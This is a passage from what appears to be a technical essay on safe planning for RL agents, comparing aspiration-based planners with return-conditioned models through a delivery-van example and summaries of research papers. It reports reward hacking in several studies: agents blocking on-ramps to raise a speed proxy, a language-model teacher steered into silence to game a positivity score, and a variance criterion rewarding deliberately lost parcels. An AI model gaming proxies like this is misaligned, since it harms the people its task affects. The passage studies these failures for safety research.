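An aspiration-based planner avoids part of the problem because it does not favour actions with high predicted returns. If it strictly minimizes damage or variance, however, the curse applies to those estimates. Choosing by softmin weakens the curse. Suppose a very large number of actions have the same true loss, and the errors in their predicted losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Softmin with an inverse temperature of 0.5 then picks actions whose loss the model underestimates by 0.5 on average. Strict minimization among 1,000 such actions picks one whose loss the model underestimates by about 3.2. This is another reason to keep the choice random, although more randomness also means choosing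 actions with a known high loss more often.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, relying more on the prior where there is less evidence. This corrects the expected result, and it can also change which option looks best, but only if some estimates are less certain than others.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that many learning methods pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. This keeps the model from fitting noise. But when the model estimates damage, zero means harmless, so the pull could make the least familiar actions look the safest.

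Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities to test whether good models avoid the curse. In their simulation, no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. A standard method, which uses a learned model to choose assignments and then a model to judge the result, still yielded estimated gains of around 60%. The curse can appear even when predictions are accurate, stable and well calibrated (predicted probabilities match observed frequencies). Using separate data to choose and to judge does not reliably prevent it. Published studies of real refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research teams established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model. The real assignments may therefore help, but the original estimates were weak evidence that they do.

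### A shortcut that looks harmless

The delivery example shows what a single error can do. Suppose the world model correctly predicts every parcel count and the damage on every route except the shortcut, where it wrongly predicts none. This could happen if the complaints about the one recorded shortcut went to another office. Suppose also that the shortcut is the fastest route and that the planner minimizes damage first and driving time second.

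| Policy | Predicted damage | True damage | Hours per run | Planner | Conditioning on 10 parcels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: usual route | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0% | 95% |
| B: careful route | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0% | 4.9% |
| C: gamble | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| D: shortcut | 0 | 1,000 | 4 | 100% | 0.125% |

B, C and D tie on predicted damage, so the planner takes the fastest of them, the shortcut, on every run and does 1,000 units of damage each time. With this world model, minimizing predicted damage leads to more damage than ignoring it. A return-conditioned model that has learned the original data exactly still averages 2.2 units, because it never uses the damage figures. Even choosing at random among the three routes that always deliver 10 parcels would average only 334.

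A conventional test would barely reveal the error, since the model is right about the damage in 999 of the 1,000 recorded runs. But the planner routinely chooses the behaviour from the one run the model gets wrong.

Softmin and filtering help less than they did with a correct model. With that model, an inverse temperature of 5.6 made the shortcut as rare under softmin on damage as in the conditioned model. At the same setting, softmin now takes the shortcut about a quarter of the time and does about 250 units of damage on average. Filtering by damage and then by variance leaves the careful route and the shortcut, and choosing between them at random does 500 units of damage on average.

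With a correct model, the same planner would choose between the careful route and the gamble, and would do no damage. It therefore does less expected damage than conditioning if the chance that the model has missed the shortcut's damage is below 2.2/1,000, or about 1 in 455. That much confidence in the model may be reasonable for a route that thousands of vans have driven, but it is hard to justify for a route with one recorded run.

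The planner does have an advantage if its designers can correct its model after a mistake. Suppose the damage is visible after the first run, the designers fix the model, and the planner does no damage from then on. Conditioning would take about 455 runs to do as much damage as the planner's first run, so over a longer period the planner would do less total damage. This argument holds only if people notice the damage and can withstand it once.

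### Finding a policy with low variance

Even with a correct model, finding a policy with a suitable mean and a low variance can be computationally far harder than finding the variance of a known policy. Dima and colleagues' backward calculation does the latter with little computation.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which remains an open question, no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

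The proof uses a task in which, with probability 1/2, the episode ends at once with a return of zero. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of numbers and either adds or subtracts each one. The variance is zero only if the second kind of episode also has a return of zero. For the list 3, 5, 8 and 10, the agent can do this with 3 − 5 − 8 + 10. In general, it has to divide the list into two groups with the same sum, which is a known NP-hard problem when the lists are long and the numbers are large.

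The same proof covers the question that matters most for an aspiration-based planner, whether some policy has exactly the target as its mean and a variance below a given limit. But Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that the question is manageable if rewards are whole numbers of moderate size. The planner adds the total reward so far to its description of the state, then solves a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, to find the probability of each action at each step. With 100 steps and rewards between −10 and 10, the running total has at most 2,001 possible values, which multiplies the number of states by at most 2,001. This is feasible for a small task where the planner counts parcels, but tracking exact sums of money could produce far more running totals.

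Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that the policy with the lowest variance can also make an agent deliberately incur losses after unexpectedly large early rewards, to keep the variance low. A van ahead of its expected total could satisfy the criterion by losing parcels. So low variance isn't a measure of safety, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power.

*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says the general problem lacks an efficient method and proposes an algorithm. Dima and colleagues' planner does not run the full search, so it may not find the lowest variance that the target allows.

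### Learning aspirations without a world model

Heitzig first supervised experiments on aspiration-based agents that did not need a world model. The agents used Q-learning, which means they estimated the return to expect after each action and corrected those estimates through experience. The experiments came from a two-month internship and used small test environments, so they show where the difficulties are but not what learning can achieve.

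The simplest agent aimed at a fixed relative position λ between the lowest and highest estimates in each state. When the agent repeatedly chose among slot machines, its return rose in proportion to λ, so a user could set λ to get a given return. In a simulated boat race, the return looked quadratic in λ. In one small task, the expected return is 20λ², so setting λ to one half gives 5 instead of the 10 a user might expect.

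A second method gave the agent a target and subtracted each reward it received from that target, as the Decision Transformer does. This can leave a target that no policy can reach. Suppose the target is 10, and the agent receives 15 by chance in half of its episodes. Its remaining target in those episodes is then −5, but it cannot lose reward. If it collects exactly 10 in the other half, it averages 12.5.

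Rescaling the aspiration to the range of feasible returns, as the later planner does, solves this problem in theory, but subtraction was usually more stable in the experiments. Early in training, the estimated returns were too low, so the agent chose maximizing actions at the start of every episode, whatever the target. Later, it began to avoid rewards towards the end of episodes, which lowered the average return.

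An agent that aims for a target return needs more accurate estimates than a maximizer does. Suppose two actions have true expected returns of 5 and 10, but the agent estimates 4 and 8. A maximizer still picks the better action. An agent with a target of 7.5 picks the better action with probability (7.5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.875 and averages about 9.4. With accurate estimates, it would pick that action with probability 0.5 and average 7.5.

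Learning the upper and lower estimates separately helped. After a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling did as well as subtraction on the slot machines and the boat race. Rescaling still performed poorly in an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit. This may be because the two estimates came from agents that had explored different parts of the grid, but the experiments did not test this.

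SatisfIA then moved to planning with known transition probabilities. This let its researchers prove that the target is met, but only by assuming that the errors behind the earlier trouble were absent. Dima and colleagues say that agents could learn the reference policies instead, and they report encouraging preliminary results for a single measure. The secondary criteria would require more, because disordering potential and similar measures depend on the transition probabilities themselves, and criteria that look ahead need another round of learning.

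Later work suggests that the failures do not rule out learning. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that tracks its reward so far and estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. A single trained agent could reach various requested scores in the video game Pong. Pong is a much harder setting than slot machines, but the objective concerns only the score, so the experiment does not test whether the agent could also learn to predict side effects.

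### Planning with a model that may be wrong

Designers can make a planner allow for its model's errors. One common method adds a penalty to an action's predicted loss when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the delivery planner adds c/√n to the predicted damage, where n is the number of recorded runs on the route and c is a weight. Among the routes that always deliver 10 parcels, the shortcut now scores c, the careful route 0.16c and the usual route 1 + 0.04c. Any positive weight puts the careful route ahead of the shortcut. If c is above about 8, the usual route comes first because it has the most recorded runs.

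This works because the number of records is, in this case, a good guide to the error. Neural networks rarely have such a simple count. Designers often train several models and use the differences between their predictions to measure uncertainty, but models trained on the same faulty record may all predict that the shortcut is harmless. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which unreliable uncertainty estimates made performance worse. They also warn that too large a penalty can stop an agent from collecting the evidence that would reduce its uncertainty.

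Chance constraints limit the probability of an event, for example by requiring that damage exceed 100 units on at most one run in 1,000. They are useful because an average can look acceptable when harm is rare and severe. A related measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst cases. If a policy does 1,000 units of damage on one run in 1,000 and none on the others, its overall average is 1, but the average of its worst 1% of runs is 100. Both methods assume that the model gives rare events roughly the right probability. The faulty delivery model predicts zero chance of damage from the shortcut, so the shortcut passes either test.

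Robust planning replaces the single model with a set of models and judges each policy by its worst result under any of them. The policy is guaranteed to do at least that well if the set includes the true environment. If the set allowed up to 1,000 units of damage on the delivery shortcut and up to 5 on the well-recorded routes, the planner would reject the shortcut. If it allowed up to 1,000 units on every route, they would all have the same worst case, and the planner could not use it to choose between them. The designers therefore need evidence about where the model could be wrong and by how much, and the records of a rarely used route provide little of it.

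Wang and colleagues find few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the resulting plans. They recommend comparing the model's uncertainty in harmless but unfamiliar situations with its uncertainty just before a safety violation. A driving model that is uncertain whenever a street looks unusual but confident about a wrong braking distance would stop the car often and still fail to prevent a crash.

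## Harms that neither the target nor the criteria mention

A planner can predict a harm correctly and still cause it, because the prediction affects its choice only if one of its criteria covers that harm. A return-conditioned model can avoid harms that nobody thought of, as long as the people in its training data avoided them, but it also repeats the harms those people caused.

### Four kinds of harm

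Suppose the delivery drivers could do four harmful things that don't change the number of parcels they deliver. On runs that delivered 10 parcels, they hardly ever drove through a park and never parked across a wheelchair ramp. But they sped past a school on 60% of these runs, and on 60% they left the engine running at stops, which woke people up.

The planner's designers wrote criteria against property damage and speeding but did not think of ramps or noise. The planner has a correct world model, applies these two criteria first and then minimizes how long the run takes. It therefore parks across the ramp and leaves the engine running, since both save a little time.

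| Harm | Drivers | Criteria | Return-conditioned model | Planner |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Driving through the park | avoided it | name it | 0.125% of runs | 0% |
| Blocking the ramp | avoided it | omit it | 0% | 100% |
| Speeding past the school | did it | name it | 60% | 0% |
| Leaving the engine running | did it | omit it | 60% | 100% |

The ramp is like the vase that people avoid knocking over without being told. The school is the opposite case, since one written criterion corrects a habit that training on the records would reproduce.

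Both rules do harm in the engine case, but whether the planner does depends on what its other criteria happen to be. If it minimized fuel instead of time, it would switch the engine off at every stop, even though nobody had considered the noise. The cost bound still limits how far conditioning can raise the drivers' own rate of harm, but nothing limits how often the planner does a harm that its criteria omit.

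Real harms are harder to sort. Unless the drivers' routes had ramps, records without blocked ramps don't show that drivers avoided blocking them. A criterion can also cover a harm that nobody imagined when writing it. For example, a penalty for reducing what other people can do would probably count the blocked ramp.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested whether keeping a policy close to a base policy prevents harms that the reward omits. In its traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The agent is rewarded for average speed, but the true goal is short commutes for everyone. When the agent maximized speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so staying close to records of human driving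 would prevent this harm even though the reward doesn't mention it.

Laidlaw and colleagues call the agent's reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. They tested this in five environments, adding a penalty for divergence from the base policy. One version of the penalty compared only the actions chosen in each situation. The other compared how often the two policies reached each combination of situation and action. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, with χ² divergence as the measure:

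| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same method |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

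Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy every time. Keeping its actions close prevented the worst results but brought no improvement for the pandemic or insulin tasks. The insulin task shows why. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, yet over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. (For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent.)

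These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate. But the method that compares situations as well as actions also worked over a wider range of strengths, so its advantage did not depend on a single setting.

All these agents were maximizing the proxy, so the disasters in the second column of results do not show what happens at a fixed return. An agent with a target of ordinary average speed can reach it without blocking an on-ramp. But it could also reach it by blocking one and driving slowly elsewhere, and a planner without a criterion for commuting time might not distinguish between the two policies.

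The theorem behind the method carries over better, because it covers any policy that stays within the situations and actions of the base policy, whether or not it maximizes anything. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If gains are in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

Suppose that episodes have a fixed length, outcomes are certain, and the target equals the average return in the data. The proxy gain is then zero. For exact conditioning on return r, the χ² divergence is at most 1/P(r) − 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and a target that 80% of episodes reached, the average true reward per step can fall by at most √(0.36 × 0.25)/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If only 1% of episodes reached the target, the limit is about 7.5 standard deviations, which is too loose to offer much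 protection.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² divergence usually did at least as well as KL divergence, which fits its stricter limit on rare actions. Russo's later work (2026) is encouraging because it shows that exact conditioning on success makes the best use of a limited χ² divergence. But Russo's limit applies to the actions in each state, and the insulin results show that keeping actions close may not be enough when a trained model repeatedly makes small errors.

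### Situations that the records leave out

A trained model has to extrapolate what people would do in situations absent from its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a policy close to these predictions can give little protection.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the records and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose no driver has ever met a flooded street. For each program that describes the drivers' behaviour, another describes the same behaviour until the first flood and completely different behaviour afterwards. Both programs fit the records equally well. If the different behaviour takes 30 extra bits to describe, the second program gets roughly 1/2³⁰, or one billionth, of the first program's weight.

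An agent that switches to the different behaviour at the first flood therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 21 nats (the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms). This limit holds however long the agent continues that behaviour. The behaviour can be very harmful, because "search for whatever earns the most reward" is a short program. More records help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

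They looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent could diverge from ordinary Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to switch to silence. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral half point. With 10 nats, the agent also shifted toward silence, but less successfully. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the original teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

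A budget of 10 nats lets the agent guarantee an event that the imitator would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was closer to the imitator than to the people whose text the imitator had learned from. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple, inhuman behaviour within a small budget. The theorem also relies on the highest-reward policies being generally simple, which the experiment did not test.

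How much of this applies at a fixed return depends on how rare that return is in the recorded runs. Exact conditioning on 10 parcels, which 80% of the runs delivered, uses only 0.22 nats. A target would have to occur in fewer than one in 22,000 runs to use 10 nats, so the silent teacher is weak evidence against ordinary targets.

Unfamiliar situations can cause trouble at ordinary targets too. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a driver would go through the flood, although no driver would, and a 99% chance of turning back. Driving through always allows 10 deliveries, and turning back allows them one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on 10 deliveries raises the chance of driving through from 1% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. The cost bound still holds for the model's own predictions, but those predictions already include a harm that people would have avoided. Retraining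 on the model's own episodes would make driving through even more likely.

In a flood, a planner needs a world model that predicts what water does to a van and its surroundings, and a criterion that counts the damage. It doesn't need information about what drivers would do, which is an advantage over the imitator if the world model includes the relevant physics. If the model learned only from dry streets, the planner may do no better than the imitator.

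Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models remain:

| Action at the flood | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drive through | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn back | 70% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Wait | 10% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

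The lowest values add up to 80%, and the imitator asks a person what to do the other 20% of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The chance of asking tends to zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for realistic tasks, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all leave out the same possibility.

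### A penalty for harms that nobody listed

Explicit criteria have their own way of reaching unnamed harms. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, on the theory that breaking things usually changes what one can do later. The designers choose one or more auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the greatest reward the agent could still collect towards that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

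λ × average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|,

where λ sets its strength.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried this in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow, die and collide. The agent earns points for tasks such as building grey cells or removing red ones. The score does not depend on the fragile green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

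Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which they did not choose with the green cells in mind. They trained a network to compress views of the game into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares the same learning method with and without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects with the penalty | Task reward with the penalty |
|---|---:|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% of the original | higher |
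| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

At least in these games, a general criterion can therefore prevent much of a harm that no one described to the agent, though it never prevented all of it. In some of the tasks without random changes, an agent with a simpler penalty for any difference from the initial state did better on side effects but collected less reward. When cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned nothing.

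Earlier tests in tiny environments had suggested that more auxiliary goals would help, but four or eight goals did not bring the expected improvement in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues also measured performance on the levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, although the penalty still reduced them.

These agents maximized task reward minus the penalty, so the result depended on λ. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving. A planner with a target return would not have this problem, because it could use the penalty only to choose among actions that keep the target within reach. It is unknown whether it would disturb fewer green cells than Turner and colleagues' agents. A moderate target would give it more options, but it would need to estimate the penalty for each one accurately.

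The penalty also misses some harms entirely, such as a courier reading customers' postcards, because this does not change what the van can do afterwards. Heitzig and Potham's more recent objective (2026) addresses a related weakness by measuring what people can achieve instead of what the agent can. It covers the blocked ramp more directly, since the ramp matters to the person in the wheelchair even if it makes no difference to the van.

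### Agents that limit their impact

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) combines a general measure of impact with a threshold. Its agents receive one reward for the task and another for their effect on the environment. The second reward is based on changes in the state of the environment, so an agent that undoes a change recovers the penalty. For example, an agent loses a point when it opens a door and gets it back when it closes the door. The threshold agent first tries to keep its impact acceptable, then maximizes its task reward.

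The researchers scored the agents with a separate measure that the agents never saw. A later study, *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), repeated the tests in four small grid games. In the box game, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. A longer route leaves the box movable. The door game penalizes open doors, and the two bottle games penalize dropped bottles.

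The table gives average hidden scores during 5,000 episodes of learning. The agent in the first column adds the two rewards. For the last column, Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact reward by 0.1 before the threshold agent used it.

| Game | Sum of rewards | Threshold agent | Threshold agent, impact × 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Box | −14.97 | 10.76 | −14.95 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | −0.63 |
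| Breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.41 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 28.72 |

The threshold was a large improvement in the first two games, but the advantage disappeared when the impact reward was ten times smaller, presumably because the same harm no longer crossed the threshold. So designers can choose the right measure of harm and still fail by setting the threshold on the wrong scale. An alternative that gives large losses extra weight, without a threshold, scored 6.54 with breakable bottles but −10.29 in the box game. After learning, the best alternative and the threshold agent performed about equally well, so they differed mostly in how many mistakes they made while learning.

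An aspiration-based planner secures the target return first and then uses impact to choose among the remaining policies, which reverses the threshold agent's priorities. In the box game, both should take the longer route if the target leaves enough time for it. If only the shortcut reaches the target, the planner pushes the box into the corner, while the threshold agent accepts a lower task reward. The experiments therefore support impact measures as a way to recognize harm, but they don't show that a planner with a demanding target would avoid causing it.

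Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also noticed that noisy estimates could mislead agents with this kind of rule. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, later identified a related problem that occurs even if the averages are correct. They gave an agent three rewards, scored as twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chance, and either outcome scores 14 − 5 = 9. The other action always gives (8, −3, −3), which scores 16 − 9 = 7. But the average outcome of the first action is (7, −3, −3), which scores only 5, so an agent that scores averages picks the worse action. In all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less, the agent ended up choosing that action.

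The same mistake can occur even when nothing in the environment is random. If an agent chooses at random between two equally good actions, it may average their different side effects and then avoid the state where both are available. Aspiration-based planners choose partly at random on purpose, so they are prone to this mistake whenever a criterion is a curved function of several averages. A planner can avoid the problem by calculating the expected score of whole outcomes, as it does for variance, but this takes more computation.

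### An experiment that would compare the two rules

No published experiment seems to compare a return-conditioned model with an aspiration-based planner at the same target in the same environment. Dima and colleagues mention decision transformers as another design that doesn't maximize, but report no tests against them. Each of the studies above changes one side of the comparison, and most of their agents maximize something.

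A direct test could use a simulated town and one set of recorded delivery runs. The return-conditioned model would learn its policy from these runs and the planner would learn its world model from them, so neither would have better information. One team of researchers would build several hidden harms into the town, some that the recorded drivers avoided and some that they regularly caused. Another team would write the planner's criteria without knowing the harms, and the first team would then check which harms the criteria covered.

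Both agents would receive the same targets, one that most drivers reached and one that only 1% reached. The researchers should compare harm only where the two agents' actual returns match, since an agent that falls short may do less harm by doing less work. The comparison would also need many runs, because even if a harm never occurs in 3,000 independent runs, the researchers can only be 95% confident that its true rate is below about one in 1,000.

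Some test runs should include a flood or another event that is missing from the records. Two more agents would help explain the results. One would imitate the drivers without a target, to show how much harm comes from selecting by return. The other would choose at random among the actions that keep the target within reach, to show how much the planner's criteria contribute.

The most important result would be how often the planner causes harms that the drivers avoided and its designers did not specifically name. If general criteria keep that rate close to the drivers', the records lose much of their special value, at least in towns like this one. If the rate is much higher, designers would have to weigh those harms against the bad habits that the return-conditioned model repeats and the planner avoids. The researchers should therefore report each kind of harm separately, because a single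 total would mostly reflect how many harms of each kind the first team put into the town.

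## Combining data and explicit criteria

Designers can combine the two rules, and each can prevent harms that the other allows. A planner can use both by treating unusual behaviour as a loss. A return-conditioned model can take a limit on harm as a second input, or it can generate plans for a planner to accept or reject.

### A planner that stays close to recorded behaviour

Dima and colleagues suggest giving the planner a default policy π₀, perhaps one learned by observing people at similar tasks, and adding KL divergence from it to the secondary criteria. If the planner would take action a in state s with probability p, its expected divergence is

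K(s, a) = log [p / π₀(a | s)] + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × K(s′), with the sum over possible next states.

K(s′) is zero in terminal states. Elsewhere it is the average of K(s′, a′) over the actions the planner would take there. An action therefore scores badly if people rarely take it, or if it leads to states where the agent would have to take actions people rarely take.

The planner can't compute p before it scores the actions, because p depends on the scores. Dima and colleagues substitute a fixed estimate such as 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of measures in the target and d + 2 is the number of candidate actions. This estimate is the same for every action, so at a single choice the ranking depends only on π₀. A planner that minimized the score would take the usual delivery route every time instead of reproducing the drivers' mixture.

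Softmin choice behaves differently. Let w be the weight on divergence multiplied by the inverse temperature β, and let L(a) be the rest of the loss. At a single choice, the probability of action a is then proportional to

π₀(a | s)^w × exp[−β × L(a)].

At w = 0, the planner ignores the default policy. At w = 1 with no other criteria, it chooses among the actions that keep the target within reach in the same proportions as people do. When w is above 1, it favours common actions more strongly than people do.

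At w = 1 the planner can reproduce return conditioning over many steps if outcomes are certain, divergence is the only criterion and the planner considers only ways of ending with exactly return r. At the last step, it chooses among the actions that reach r in the same proportions as people do. Its divergence from a state s′ is then −log P(r | s′), the smallest possible value. One step earlier, softmin gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a | s) × P(r | s′), as Bayes' rule does for a return-conditioned model. The same holds at every earlier step.

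In the delivery example with an average target of 10, routes A to D all qualify. The table uses softmin on damage with the earlier inverse temperature of 5.6 and adds divergence from the drivers' policy. In the last column, the world model wrongly predicts that the shortcut does no damage.

| w | Average damage, correct model | Average damage, faulty model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.6 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 23 |
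| 1 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Even a weight of 0.5 removes about nine tenths of the damage that the faulty model causes. At a weight of 2, the model's error hardly matters, but the planner almost always takes the usual route and gains little from the information that the careful route is better.

An action that people never take has infinite divergence, so the planner avoids it at any positive weight. This protects the wheelchair ramp, but it also rules out harmless new solutions. If every way of reaching the target is new, the criterion can't rank them. A learned default policy usually avoids the infinities by giving every action some probability, but the planner then relies on the policy's predictions in unfamiliar situations. Dima and colleagues propose the criterion without testing it, so nobody knows yet what weight would work in a realistic task.

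### A model with a target for harm

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds a target for cost to the Decision Transformer's target for reward. The cost is the number of steps at which the agent violates a constraint, and the training records mark each of these steps. The user might ask for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and the program updates both targets after every step.

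Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the formula for reweighting behaviour still applies when a pair of return and cost replaces the return. A request for 10 parcels and no damage matches only the 39 careful runs, so an exact model always takes the careful route. As before, always taking that route can make an unrecorded harm 25.6 times as common, rather than 1.25 times.

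Bai and colleagues also extend the theorem on how far a model can fall short of its target. They replace the share of records that match the return target with the share that match both the return and cost targets. The new share can't be larger, so adding a cost target never strengthens the guarantee. As stated, their theorem limits how far the cost can fall *below* its target, which is the harmless direction. If the number of steps is fixed, the mirror-image argument used for returns also limits how far the cost can exceed its target.

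Users normally want a ceiling on cost, not an exact amount. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out that few recorded episodes may lie close to the ceiling, and those few can be poor examples. In a simple driving simulation, a car earned more for going faster but incurred a cost above a speed of 10. A model trained only on runs at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and crossing the limit.

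Su and colleagues' method discards every episode above the limit and relabels the rest as if each had reached it. With a damage limit of 1 in the delivery example, the usual and careful runs would both be labeled 1. A model asked for 10 parcels would then take the usual route 95% of the time and the careful route 5% of the time, causing an average damage of 0.95. Because 79.9% of the records qualify, discarding the others can increase unrecorded harms by only about a quarter. The models met the limit on 35 of 38 tasks, but the designers have to fix the limit before training.

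The two targets can also conflict. If no recorded episode combines the requested reward with the requested cost, a model might miss either of them. Liu and colleagues add training examples with impossible pairs of targets and attach each pair to the most rewarding episode within the cost limit. The model thereby learns to give up reward before safety. They tested this on five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10:

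| Model | Average reward | Average cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer without the added examples | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Full constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

The last two met the limit on all five tasks. A cost input alone was not enough, since that model exceeded the limit more than fourfold on average.

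The full method did less well on a broader benchmark. Bai and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks with three limits each, and its average cost exceeded the limit on 11 tasks. Their own version exceeded the limit on 5. It penalizes a learned estimate of the cost and gives more weight to episodes with high return and low cost. Work on the method continues with *CORMA* (2026), which addresses several constraints at once.

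### Testing the targets before relying on them

A user can also leave the trained model as it is and change the request. If a model incurs a cost of 45 when the user asks for 20, a lower request may bring the actual cost under 20. Wachi and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure called Provably Lifetime Safe RL, or PLS:

1. The designers train a constrained Decision Transformer on the records.
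2. They choose a pair of reward and cost targets that they know to be safe. In the experiments with a limit of 20, the starting cost targets were between 0 and 5.
3. The agent runs 20 episodes with this pair and measures its average reward and cost.
4. The program fits one Gaussian process to the rewards and another to the costs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. From a few noisy measurements, it estimates the function's value everywhere and attaches a standard deviation to each estimate.
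5. The program adds new pairs to the safe set if even a pessimistic estimate of their cost is within the limit.
6. Among the safe pairs that might help to enlarge the set, the agent tests the one with the most uncertain cost. Steps 4 to 6 then repeat.
7. When little uncertainty remains, the agent searches the safe set for the pair with the highest reward.

The pessimistic estimate is the estimated cost plus α standard deviations, where

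α = √(2 log[Nj²π² / (6Δ)]).

Here N is the number of candidate pairs, j is the number of the test, Δ is the allowed chance of failure and π is the usual constant. With 100 pairs and Δ = 5%, α is about 4.0 at the first test and 5.0 at the tenth. At the first test, a pair with an estimated cost of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a pessimistic cost of 18, which is within a limit of 20. If the standard deviation were 2.5, the pessimistic cost would be 22 and the agent would not try the pair.

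The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair the agent tries has an expected cost within the limit, though single episodes can still exceed it. The theorem assumes that the starting pair is safe, that the Gaussian process describes the true costs and the measurement noise, and that the cost changes by at most a known constant L per unit of distance between pairs. Wachi and colleagues' theorem relating target to actual return justifies the Gaussian process when there are many records.

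In the experiments, Wachi and colleagues set L to zero. Taken literally, a value of zero would mean that the cost does not depend on the targets, so safety in practice relied on the statistical estimates. They acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur because an accurate Gaussian process is not always available. When a violation occurred, the procedure soon returned to safe targets.

They compared PLS with six other methods on nine robot tasks at a cost limit of 20. Only PLS met the limit on every task. The table compares it with the constrained Decision Transformer on four tasks, including the two where that model exceeded the limit. The ordinary targets are the cost limit and the highest recorded reward. The table gives costs as multiples of the limit and scales rewards so that the lowest recorded is 0 and the highest is 1.

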